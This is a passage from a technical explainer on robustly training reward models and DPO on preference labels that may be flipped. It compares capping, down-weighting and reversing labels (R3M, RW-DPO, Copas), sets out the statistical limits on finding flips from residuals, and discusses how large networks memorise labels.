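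None of this deals with leverage. Croux and Haesbroeck showed in 2003 that the influence of an observation on Bianco and Yohai's estimator is still unbounded, and they added a further weight that shrinks as $x_i$ gets further from a robust centre of the data. The two methods for preference labels described below have no such weight and use only the margin.

Copas took a different route in *Binary regression models for contaminated data* (1988), and Carroll and Pederson followed with *On robustness in the logistic regression model* (1993). Copas put the possibility of a flip into the probability model. If every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being a flip, the probability of seeing it is

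$$q=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m),$$

and the loss is $-\log q$. Differentiating gives the pull as the ordinary residual times the weight

$$w=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{q}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ the weight is 0.88 at a margin of 3, 0.80 at 0, 0.49 at −2, 0.28 at −3 and 0.05 at −5. Assuming that one label in ten is flipped therefore gives a redescending weight function, because a flip explains a very improbable label better than a wrong score does. The method needs a value for $\varepsilon$, but *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) obtains a weight function without one.

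*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) works out a second interpretation of the same model, for a later version by Bootkrajang and Kaban. Each example enters the fit twice, once with its label and once with the opposite label, and each copy is weighted by the current probability that its label is the true one. The model is then refitted, the probabilities are recomputed, and the process repeats, so this is effectively iterative reweighting. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a margin of −3, the stated label gets a weight of 0.31 and its opposite 0.69. The net pull is still toward the stated label, at 0.26, because the model already agrees with the opposite label and that copy pulls very little. Under a constant flip rate below one half, the net pull shrinks but never changes direction.

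### Giving each label its own shift

Another way to discount an outlier is to treat it as if it were closer to the fit. In *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, She and Owen (2010) add a shift $\gamma_i$ to the prediction for each observation in a linear regression and penalize the shift by $\lambda|\gamma_i|$ (an L1 penalty, which leaves most shifts at exactly zero). They prove that this gives the same coefficients as Huber's estimator. In the previous section's example of five numbers, the Huber fit was 3.50, the 20 had a residual of 16.5, and the limit on the pull was 1.99. With $\lambda=1.99$, the best shift for the 20 is 14.5, which in effect changes it to 5.5. The fit is then the plain mean of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5.5, which is again 3.50.

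Lee, MacEachern and Jung (2012), in *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency*, call the result an effective loss, meaning the loss that remains after every shift is set to its best value. For squared error, the effective loss is Huber's. A weight and a penalised shift are therefore two descriptions of the same method, and She and Owen show that every M-estimator of the usual kind has a corresponding shift rule.

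Tibshirani extended the shifts to logistic regression to handle annotation errors. The probability of a positive label becomes $\sigma(x_i^\top\beta+\gamma_i)$, again with an L1 penalty on the shifts. The problem stays convex, so the starting point does not matter, and standard software can fit it because adding a shift for each example is the same as adding an indicator feature for that example. A developer who believes that at most 15% of labels are wrong can choose $\lambda$ so that at most 15% of the shifts are nonzero.

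In a simulation with 500 training examples and 30% of one class's labels flipped, the shifts raised accuracy from 80.4% to 84.2%. With no labels flipped, they did not reduce accuracy. In a medical dataset of 62 tissue samples, biologists suspected that nine were mislabelled. The method gave a non-zero shift to seven samples, all of them among those nine.

Whether shifts beat a constant flip rate depended on the kind of error. With 50 features and random flips of the negative class, the label-flipping model reached 87.1% and the shifts only 81.1%, but that model assumes random flips at a constant rate. When Tibshirani flipped every negative example in one stretch of a single feature, both methods improved results by about the same amount, from 87.1% to 91.2% with the label-flipping model and to 91.7% with the shifts. A filter that discards examples whose neighbours have a different label gained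 nothing there, because the neighbours' labels were wrong too.

On real text the order reversed, and shifts did better than the label-flipping model. The task was to decide whether a word named a person, and the training labels came from a crowd worker of about average reliability. Shifts raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 81.2 to 83.2. The label-flipping model estimated that no labels were flipped, which reduced it to ordinary logistic regression. Tibshirani explains that with 394,000 features for 224,000 examples, the classifier was flexible enough to fit the wrong labels, so a flip rate wasn't needed to account for them.

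### R3M: a cap on the pull

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to reward models and call the method R3M. Each comparison gets a shift $\delta_i$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i\bigl[-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\bigr],\qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

over the reward model and the shifts together. For a fixed reward model, each shift is a separate problem with a simple solution. Raising $\delta$ from zero lowers the first term at the rate $1-\sigma(m+\delta)$, which is the residual after the shift, and raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. If the residual is no larger than $\lambda$ to begin with, a shift costs more than it saves and $\delta$ stays at zero. Otherwise $\delta$ rises until the residual has come down to $\lambda$, which happens when $m+\delta=\log(1/\lambda-1)$. A negative shift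 only makes the label less likely, so it never helps. Together this gives the update in the paper:

$$\delta=\max\bigl\{0,\ \log(1/\lambda-1)-m\bigr\}.$$

The reward model then takes an ordinary gradient step on the shifted margin. The pull in that step is the residual after the shift, which is the smaller of $1-\sigma(m)$ and $\lambda$. Dividing by the original residual gives the weight that the shift amounts to:

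$$w=\min\Bigl\{1,\ \frac{\lambda}{1-\sigma(m)}\Bigr\}.$$

This is Huber's weight function, with the residual of the comparison in place of the scaled residual and $\lambda$ in place of $k$. With $\lambda=0.5$ it gives:

| Margin | Residual | Shift | Weight | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
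| −2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The Huber weight has the same formula as in regression, but it discounts suspicious labels much less. In regression, the weight can get arbitrarily close to zero because the residual in its denominator can grow without limit. The residual of a comparison never exceeds 1, so the weight never falls below $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ allows smaller weights, but it also discounts labels that don't contradict the model. With $\lambda=0.1$, a label at a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.105, but the formula also reduces the weight of every other label with a margin below 2.2. A label at a margin of 0, where the model assigns both answers equal probability, falls to 0.20. Whatever the value of $\lambda$, even the label that contradicts the model most strongly keeps more than half the weight of a label at a margin of 0.

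The cap also brings back the bias that Bianco and Yohai removed, since R3M's objective contains no correction for it. If the reward model can fit each kind of comparison separately and all labels are honest, a true margin $m^*>0$ comes out, for $\lambda\le 0.5$, as

$$m=\log\Bigl(\frac{e^{m^*}}{\lambda}-1\Bigr).$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, a true margin of 0.2 becomes 0.37 and a true margin of 3 becomes 3.67. The order stays the same, so this may not matter to a developer who only ranks answers. But with $\lambda=0.2$, even the slightest true preference gets a margin of at least 1.39, and the distinction between slight preferences and moderately clear ones largely disappears.

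R3M provably recovers the true reward if the share of wrong labels shrinks to zero as the data grow. The proof uses an objective in which the log-likelihood is averaged over $n$ comparisons but the penalty is not, with $\lambda=1/n$. Multiplying through by $n$ gives a penalty of 1 per unit of shift. Since no residual reaches 1, every shift stays at zero and the method is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore shows that a few wrong labels do little harm to the standard fit, but it gives no reason to prefer the capped one. The support for R3M has to come from its experiments, in which it usually did better than standard training.

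### RW-DPO: a weight that can fall to zero and beyond

In ordinary regression, She and Owen had already found the L1 penalty inadequate. On an artificial test set of 75 observations whose first ten are outliers with high leverage, it flagged four good observations and none of the ten. A redescending rule, which leaves small residuals alone and removes large ones completely, found all ten and flagged nothing else. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu make the corresponding change for preference labels in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They themselves compare their method (RW-DPO) to iteratively reweighted least squares with a MAD scale.

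Each comparison gets a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the label reports the true preference and not its opposite. The probability of the label is then

$$q=w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m).$$

This is Copas's formula with a separate flip probability, $1-w$, for every comparison. At $w=1$ the model trusts the label and trains on it as in DPO. At $w=\tfrac12$ the probability is one half whatever the margin, so the label has no effect. At $w=0$ the model trains on the reversed label. The pull at any weight is

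$$\frac{(2w-1)\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)}{q},$$

which is positive above one half and negative below it.

A contradicted label with reliability weight $w$ above one half keeps at most a fraction $2w-1$ of its ordinary pull, so the weight is not itself a multiplier on the pull. For example, a weight of 0.73 removes at least 54% of the pull, whereas a multiplier of 0.73 would remove only 27%.

With one free weight per label, the data alone cannot determine the answer. Maximizing the likelihood would set $w=0$ for every comparison that the model contradicts, even slightly, leaving only comparisons that fit the model. To prevent this, we add a penalty that depends on $-\log w$, which is zero for a trusted label and grows as trust falls. The penalty rises steeply at first, so small disagreements do not justify lowering a label's weight. It then flattens, and lowering the weight below a saturation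 value $w_{\text{sat}}$ adds no further penalty, so the penalty for discounting a completely reversed label is finite.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train with ordinary DPO and set every weight to 1.
2. Compute the margins and their robust scale $\hat s$ (the MAD with its usual factor), and set $z=m/\hat s$.
3. Update each weight from $z$ and its previous value.
4. Retrain on the original margins with the new weights.
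5. Repeat from step 2.

The scale in step 2 measures how spread out the margins are, whereas in regression it measures the size of typical errors. Language models tend to produce larger margins as training goes on, and discounting the labels that contradict the model enlarges them further, so a fixed cutoff would flag more and more comparisons. Suppose seven comparisons have margins of −2, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Their median is 1.5, the median distance from it is 1, and the scale is 1.48, so the first comparison has $z=-1.35$. If training doubles every margin, the scale doubles too and $z$ stays the same. The algorithm does not subtract the median, so a negative $z$ still means that the model contradicts the label.

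For step 3, Luo and colleagues replace the curved penalty at each pass with a straight line that touches it at the current weight. The slope of that line is

$$\kappa=(e^c-1)\Bigl(1-\frac{\log w}{\log w_{\text{sat}}}\Bigr)\quad\text{for } w>w_{\text{sat}},\qquad \kappa=0\ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $c$ is the cut, the number of scale units of disagreement at which discounting begins. The best weight then has a closed form. It is 1 if $z\ge0$, and under the Bradley-Terry model the formula for $z<0$ simplifies to

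$$w_{\text{new}}=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\cdot\frac{1}{1-e^{-|z|}}\right\}.$$

On the first pass $w=1$ and the formula becomes $(1-e^{-c})/(1-e^{-|z|})$, which is below 1 exactly when $z<-c$. Every label that matches the model's prediction, or contradicts it only mildly, keeps full weight. This avoids the objection to the bisquare that it slightly discounts everything.

Consider a label at $z=-2$, with a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3. The first slope is $e-1=1.72$, so the new weight is $0.632/0.865=0.73$. The lower weight reduces the slope to 1.27, which makes further distrust cheaper, and the second pass gives 0.65. If the margin stays where it is and the scale is 1, the passes continue like this:

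| Pass | Reliability weight | Pull towards the label |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 13 | 0.45 | −0.02 |
| 18 | 0 | −0.12 |

The first pass removes 83% of the label's effect, and by the ninth almost none is left. After that, the label begins to count in favour of the other answer. In a real run, retraining the model changes the margin, so the number of passes would differ.

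With these settings, the weight falls to zero for any label with $z$ below $-1.87$ and settles at an intermediate value for $z$ between $-1.87$ and $-1$. The intermediate values arise partly because the algorithm starts from full trust and moves downhill, so it stops at the first local minimum it reaches, as the bisquare loop did. Reversing a label at $z$ improves its log-likelihood by exactly $|z|$, and the full penalty for a reversal here is 1.03. At $z=-1.5$, the algorithm settles at a weight of 0.71 and a penalised loss of 1.51, although a weight of zero would reduce the loss to 1.24.

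The initial fit also matters because reversing every label and replacing every $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a model with all its preferences backwards fits the labels just as well. Only the penalty and the initial ordinary DPO fit favour the version in which most labels are treated as correct. If wrong labels have already turned that first fit in the wrong direction, later passes can keep it there.

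The settings also determine whether a label can reverse. Luo and colleagues used a cut of 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005 in their language-model runs. At that cut, reversal requires a saturation weight above 0.173, so no label could reverse, and the most contradicted ones settled near 0.54. They accurately describe this as down-weighting, but a contradicted label at 0.54 keeps at most 8% of its pull, so the method tested on language models was close to one that discards suspicious labels. It also departed from the full loop by using plain DPO for only the first 7% of updates, recomputing weights batch by batch, and taking the scale from the 2,000 most recent margins.

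### Capping, discarding or reversing

The treatments differ most on the labels that the model contradicts most strongly. The table shows a label's pull under each treatment, and a negative value means that the pull is toward the other answer.

| Treatment | Margin −1 | Margin −2 | Margin −3 | Margin −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Cap at 0.5 (R3M) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
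| Constant flip rate of 10% (Copas) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Discard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

At large negative margins, reversing a label has nearly the same effect as discarding it, because the model already agrees with the reversed label and training on it adds little. Nearly all the benefit comes from removing the original label's influence. In simulations, Luo and colleagues found that allowing reversal did not improve the estimated direction of preference. When they chose the settings on clean validation data, the best settings mostly down-weighted suspicious labels, because reversing even a few correct labels did more harm than reversing a flipped label did good. Reversal is more useful for repairing a dataset than for training a good reward model.

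The harm each treatment does when a label is honest is easier to see in a group of comparisons that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose there are 1,000 of them with a true margin of 3, so that honest annotators would give about 953 labels for the better answer and 47 for the other. If 10% of these labels are then flipped at random, about 138 will favour the worse answer, of which 95 are flips and 43 are honest. All 138 have the same residual, so any rule based on residuals has to treat them alike.

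Ordinary training gives a margin of 1.83. Capping each label's pull at 0.5 raises it to 2.44, which is closer to the truth, but not because the cap identifies flipped labels. The cap raises margins whether or not there are flips, and on the unflipped labels it would have given 3.67. Copas's likelihood recovers the true margin of 3 if someone supplies the correct flip rate. Discarding or reversing all 138 contrary labels leaves nothing to limit the margin, which then grows until something else in training stops it. Redescending weights thus remove the 43 honest contrary labels along with the 95 flips, and those 43 were the only evidence that the preference was less than certain.

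## Which wrong labels can a residual reveal?

In the last example, 95 of the 138 contrary labels were flips. The share was that high because the true margin was 3. When two answers are closer in quality, honest annotators choose the lower-scoring one more often, so a large residual is weaker evidence of an error.

### One label and a known margin

Suppose a developer has the true scores, with no fitting error. One answer scores higher by $d$, and one annotator has labelled the comparison. An honest annotator picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(d)$ and the worse one with probability $1/(1+e^d)$. A flip reverses the label an honest annotator would have given, so it swaps these two probabilities.

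If honest and flipped labels are equally common, the best rule is to call a label a flip when it favours the worse answer. The rule fails when an honest annotator picks the worse answer, and also when a flip turns such a choice into a label for the better one. Either way the chance of a mistake is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d}},$$

and Luo and colleagues prove that no rule does better. The error is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4.

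Flips are normally much rarer than honest labels, which makes a contrary label less suspicious. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are flips, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{flip}\mid\text{contrary label})=\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma(d)}{\varepsilon\,\sigma(d)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-d)}=\frac{\varepsilon e^{d}}{\varepsilon e^{d}+1-\varepsilon}.$$

In terms of odds, a contrary label multiplies the odds of a flip by $e^d$. With 10% flips the odds start at 1 to 9. A margin of 2 multiplies them by 7.4, giving 7.4 to 9, or 45%. For 1,000 comparisons with the same margin, 100 of them with flipped labels, the numbers are:

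| True margin | Contrary labels from flips | Contrary labels from honest annotators | Share that are flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 1 | 73 | 242 | 23% |
| 2 | 88 | 107 | 45% |
| 3 | 95 | 43 | 69% |
| 4 | 98 | 16 | 86% |
| 6 | 100 | 2 | 98% |

A contrary label is more likely than not to be a flip only if the margin exceeds $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This threshold is 2.2 when 10% of labels are flipped, 2.9 at 5% and 4.6 at 1%. Below the threshold, a developer who wants to misclassify as few labels as possible should flag nothing. In a cleaner dataset, a preference therefore has to be clearer before a residual can reveal an error.

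A graded weight can still make some use of weaker evidence. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability from Bayes' rule as the weight, and replaces $1-\varepsilon$ with an estimated reliability for each annotator. For an annotator with 90% reliability, a contrary label at a margin of 2 gets a weight of 0.55, and the reversed label gets 0.45.

Estimating how many labels are flipped is also easier than identifying which ones. At a margin of 1, flipping 10% of labels raises the share of contrary labels from 26.9% to 31.5%. This difference is easy to measure over 10,000 comparisons, even though no single label can be classified confidently. Cao and colleagues prove that their updates recover each annotator's true reliability, provided the model's probabilities are already correct and not all equal to one half.

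### Flips also shrink the margins

In practice the margins come from the same labels. As noted earlier, 10% random flips reduce a true margin of 4 to 2.05. With a margin of 2.05, the formula gives a 46% chance that a contrary label is a flip, but the correct figure is 86%.

A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would never assign a contrary label a probability below 10%, so its margins would never exceed $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, the margin at which the formula reaches 50%. Anyone who took those margins for the true ones would never find a label more likely to be flipped than not.

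The distortion is hard to undo because only close comparisons reveal the scale of the margins. On clear comparisons, nearly all honest labels favour the better answer, whether the margin is 8 or 16. Luo and colleagues point out that a flipped label on a close comparison looks like an ordinary honest choice, so frequent flips there bias every estimate of the scale. The order of the answers is less vulnerable because the clear comparisons determine it.

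### How clear are real preferences?

If every comparison had the same margin and no labels were flipped, the 73% agreement that earlier studies found between annotators would imply a margin of 1.65. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest similar margins, roughly 1.7 for choices first called "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better". At a margin of 1.7 with 10% of labels flipped, 38% of contrary labels are flips.

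An average can hide a wide spread, though. An even mix of toss-ups and comparisons with a margin of 4 would also produce 73% agreement, but residuals would be useless on the toss-ups and quite informative on the rest.

There is some evidence of such a spread in HH-RLHF. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on it and averaged their margins. They then sorted the validation comparisons by average margin and had GPT-4 label them independently. GPT-4's labels matched the original ones on 16.4% of the 500 comparisons with the lowest margins, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. GPT-4 may share some preferences with the reward models that annotators do not, but the result suggests that the most strongly contradicted labels are often wrong. In one comparison near zero, the user wanted help with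 an outdoor running routine. One answer asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program the user was looking for. The average margin was 0.0027, too small for a residual to reveal a flipped label.

About 25% of the training labels had a negative average margin. These could all be honest labels, because honest annotators would produce just as many contrary labels if every true margin were 1.1. Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on the labels with the lowest margins did worse than guessing. That could happen without any flipped labels, because even honest contrary labels favour the answer that most people like less.

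*RLTHF* (2025) went further and reversed every label with a negative margin, 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summarisation dataset TL;DR, then used the result as ground truth. A language model trained on the reversed labels improved more than one trained on the originals, and the paper concluded that reversal had corrected more labels than it spoiled. But training can also improve when reversal replaces an honest minority choice with the majority one, even though the original label was not a mistake. The paper acknowledges that errors and hard-to-judge examples are mixed together in the margins.

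Experiments with deliberately flipped labels allow a direct check. Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and counted what their method flagged while training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Labels flipped | Flips that the method flagged | Unflipped labels that it flagged | Share of flagged labels that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
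| 10% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

With 10% of labels flipped, the 24% in the last column is close to what Bayes' rule gives for a true margin of 1. Some of the unflipped labels may already have been wrong, so the real share of errors among the flagged labels could be higher.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, report a similar level of detection for a method that uses the margin to split each label's weight between correct, flipped and tied. With 20% of labels corrupted, a random flipped label received a higher flip weight than a random untouched one 73.1% of the time. Using the true scores would give the same figure if every true margin were 1. Among untouched labels, one that an independent reward model disagreed with received a higher flip weight than one it agreed with 77.9% of the time. The flip weight therefore picks up much besides the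 injected flips, and Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset.

Detection is far better when only clear comparisons contain flips. Luo and colleagues simulated this with a linear model whose true margins had a standard deviation of 4. They flipped 5% or 10% of all labels, choosing only comparisons whose margin exceeded a threshold:

| Smallest margin with flips | Flips that the method flagged | Share of flagged labels that were flips | Flips fully reversed, with settings chosen for that purpose |
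|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 83% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 87% | 87% | 37% |
| 3.5 | 95% | 91% | 56% |
| 4.5 | 98% | 94% | 85% |

The design makes wrong labels easier to detect in two ways. Few comparisons are close when margins vary this much, and at the highest threshold up to about 40% of the labels on eligible comparisons were flipped, so a contrary label there was suspicious from the start.

### Finding every flip

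Luo and colleagues prove that a test can find every flipped label, with high probability, if there are many comparisons and the preferences are clear enough. Their theorem assumes that the true scores are known and that each of the $n$ comparisons has one label. If every margin is at least $(1+a)\log n$ for some fixed $a>0$, the probability that the best test classifies all the labels correctly tends to one as $n$ grows.

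At such a margin, the test fails on a given comparison with probability at most $e^{-d}\le n^{-(1+a)}$. The proof adds these probabilities over all $n$ comparisons, so the chance of at least one failure is at most $n\cdot n^{-(1+a)}=n^{-a}$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Conversely, suppose that a fixed share of the comparisons have margins below some fixed bound and that each label is as likely to be flipped as honest. Then, for any method, the probability of failing to identify exactly which labels were flipped tends to one as the number of comparisons grows. Given the scores, the label on one comparison carries no information about whether another was flipped, so the chance of classifying them all correctly is the product of the separate chances. At a margin of 2, each chance is 0.88, and the product over 100 comparisons is about three in a million.

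The same reasoning applies to margins that grow too slowly. If every margin equals half of $\log n$, the best test makes about $\sqrt n$ mistakes. For the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, $\log n$ is 12, and margins of 6 would still leave about 400 labels misclassified. A margin of 12 means an honest annotator would choose the worse answer about once in 160,000 tries, and no dataset of human preferences is likely to consist of comparisons that clear.

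### What the consistency theorems assume

A reward model can be accurate without a complete list of flips. Luo and colleagues prove that their reweighting loop finds the right direction of preference, meaning the coefficients up to a common scale, even when a fixed fraction of labels is flipped. The share of flips it misses and the share of honest labels it flags both tend to zero. The main assumptions are:

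- The margin is a linear function of a fixed number of bounded features, and few comparisons have features that make them close calls.
- Every label is either honest or reversed, with no intermediate reliability.
- The true margins grow with the dataset, faster than $\log n$.
- The cut, the level of disagreement at which discounting begins, shrinks to zero.
- The initial fit points in the right direction, with an error that vanishes as $n$ grows.

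The argument covers one pass of the loop. With margins this large, almost all honest labels on clear comparisons favour the better answer. A fit that points in roughly the right direction therefore agrees with those honest labels and disagrees with the flipped ones, so the weights are nearly correct outside a narrowing band of close comparisons. Refitting with those weights misorders few comparisons, so the next pass starts from a good fit.

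The theorem depends most on its third assumption, which is hard to defend for human preferences. It requires annotators to become more decisive about the same kinds of answers as the dataset grows. The theorem also covers only a fixed number of passes. It does not show that later passes improve the fit, because its bound on the error in direction more than triples with each pass. A further result allows the cut to stay fixed, but not with the settings Luo and colleagues used on their language model. With those settings, they expect, at best, a bias comparable in size to the flip rate.

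Bukharin and colleagues make a different assumption for R3M, the method that caps each label's pull. Let $s$ be the number of wrong labels and $N$ the number of separate scores to estimate. Their theorem implies that, with high probability,

$$\text{average squared error in the margins}\;\le\;\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n}+\frac{C N}{n}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards and the label shifts can be. The second term vanishes as data accumulate. The first vanishes only if wrong labels become an ever smaller share of the total, for example 100 among 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 among a million. If the share stays at 10%, the first term never falls below 25.6, because $\gamma$ is at most $1/4$. The theorem then allows typical margin errors of about 5, larger than most real margins are likely to be.

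Luo and colleagues object that the share of wrong labels in preference data does not shrink as people collect more data. This is a fair criticism of the R3M theorem, but much the same objection applies to their own growing margins.

### What three or five labels add

Labels from other annotators help to identify a flipped label because they help to show whether the comparison was clear or close. If the true margin were known and flips occurred independently, these labels would add nothing about whether a particular label was a flip.

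Take the even mix of toss-ups and margins of 4, with 10% flips. The reward model correctly favours answer A on the clear comparisons but cannot tell which comparisons are clear. One annotator has chosen B. The chance that this label is a flip depends on the other labels:

| Labels on the comparison | Chance that a given label for B is a flip |
|---|---|
| One, for B | 24% |
| Three: two for A, one for B | 42% |
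| Five: four for A, one for B | 63% |
| Three: one for A, two for B | 16% |
| Five: two for A, three for B | 13% |

Each further label for A makes it more likely that A is clearly better, so the chance that a label for B is wrong rises towards the 86% that applies at a known margin of 4. A split vote suggests that the two responses are close, which gives little reason to discount any of the labels.

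Extra labels help more when one error affects all of them, for instance when software stores the two answers in the wrong order. If 10% of comparisons are swapped this way and the margin is 1, one contrary label raises the chance of a swap to 23%. Three labels, all contrary, multiply the prior odds by $e^3$ and raise the chance to 69%, and five raise it to 94%.

Repeated labels also improve the data without identifying any flip. With 10% independent flips, the chance that the majority favours the worse answer is:

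| True margin | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 24% | 18% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 11% | 4% | 1% |

The improvement is smallest for close calls, and collecting three labels for every comparison triples the labelling cost. A cheaper plan is to collect two more labels only where the model's prediction differs from the first label. If that happens on 25% of comparisons, as in HH-RLHF, the plan adds 50% to the cost instead of 200%. Training on all the individual labels is better than training on the majority label, because a majority vote would discard many honest minority choices along with the flipped labels.

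Some datasets already have repeated labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as having four labels for each of 10,461 comparisons, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. After filtering by length, 26% of the annotations were ties. An interface without a tie option would have forced those annotators to pick a side, and neither choice would have been wrong. Two labels per item often don't produce a majority. In the data that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so the "majority" label for those items depended on a tie-breaking convention.

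Residuals are therefore most useful for finding misclicks, swapped records and similar errors on comparisons where nearly everyone would agree. On close calls, a flipped label and an honest choice leave almost the same residual, so no weight function can separate them.

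## What changes when the model is a large neural network?

Even on a clear comparison, a flipped label has a large residual only while the model fails to fit it. A linear model with 20 coefficients cannot fit thousands of arbitrary labels, but a network with a billion parameters can.

### Memorized labels leave no residual

If a network can memorize individual labels, every comparison in effect has a leverage close to one, so each label can pull the fit to itself, as the point at (20, 0) did with the straight line. For example, a flipped label with a margin of −3 has a residual of 0.95. If training on that label raises the margin to 2, the residual drops to 0.12, and both R3M and RW-DPO give the label its full weight again.

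In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured how much of a reward model's fit comes from memorization. For each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, they trained 25 reward models with 1 billion parameters each on different subsets of the data, so that 20 models had trained on any given comparison and five had not. A comparison's memorization score is the average probability that the 20 models give its label minus the average from the other five.

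After three passes through the data, the models had memorized most of the labels. The training loss fell sharply at the start of each new pass, when the same comparisons came up again. Accuracy on new comparisons was highest after one pass. By the third, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Training updated only about 2% of the models' parameters, in small added matrices called LoRA adapters. Earlier studies found that training with adapters leads to less memorization than full training.

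Memorization was strongest where people had expressed a clear preference. That is unfortunate, because clear comparisons are the ones on which a residual can reveal a flip. (For PRISM, the training loss itself used the strength of each preference, which may explain part of the pattern, but it also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not.)

Developers often avoid the problem by training reward models for a single pass over the data. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a Cohere language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass. Ouyang and colleagues also used one pass for InstructGPT, but found that the model still overfit if they shuffled all the comparisons together, because each answer in a ranking of nine then appeared in eight comparisons.

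A second pass is not always harmful. Luo and colleagues trained a language model with plain DPO and LoRA adapters. When they flipped no labels, a second pass raised the model's accuracy on clean test comparisons from 64.7% to 66.7%. When they flipped 30% of labels, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.9% to 65.3%, though the judged quality of the model's answers still improved. How quickly memorization sets in probably depends on the learning rate and how many parameters are trained.

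### When training cancels the weights

If training continues until the network fits every label, the weights may have little effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, this effect had almost disappeared. It also faded when they flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could fit those too.

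The logistic loss explains why. For a label that the network already fits well, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m+\log(1/w))}.$$

A weight of 1/256 therefore has the same effect as adding 5.5 to the margin, which is a large change while typical margins are 2 or 3. But a network that fits every label can keep reducing the loss by enlarging all its margins, so they grow until 5.5 is negligible. For linear models, earlier theory shows that the decision boundary converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, however the examples are weighted.

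The weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments were fixed, but IRLS weights change as the model does. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to weights learned along with the model. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, then covered any weights that change during training, provided they settle at values above zero. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.) They proved that linear models with more coefficients than observations, and very wide networks, end up almost the same with or without such weights if training continues until the fit is perfect.

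For example, suppose a linear model with two coefficients is trained on one observation with features (1, 2) and target 5. Under squared loss, gradient descent from zero can only move the coefficients along the direction (1, 2), and it stops when they reach (1, 2), where the fit is exact. Giving the observation a weight of 0.1 makes the step from any given point ten times smaller, but the coefficients still end up at (1, 2). With a weight of zero, they never move from zero.

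Discarding a label is therefore different from giving it a tiny weight. *Contextures* (2025) notes that deleting samples would change the final model even though reweighting them would not, and Byrd and Lipton saw this when they removed examples of one class. If training is long, this favours redescending rules that discard labels over a cap such as R3M's. R3M's weight never reaches zero, and it returns to one once the network has fitted a flipped label.

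Regularization can keep the weights effective, but only by worsening the fit to the training data. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients, restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. According to Zhai and colleagues, the penalty must be strong enough to lower training performance significantly. A developer would then have to choose the penalty's strength partly to keep the weights effective, which is an awkward way to control them.

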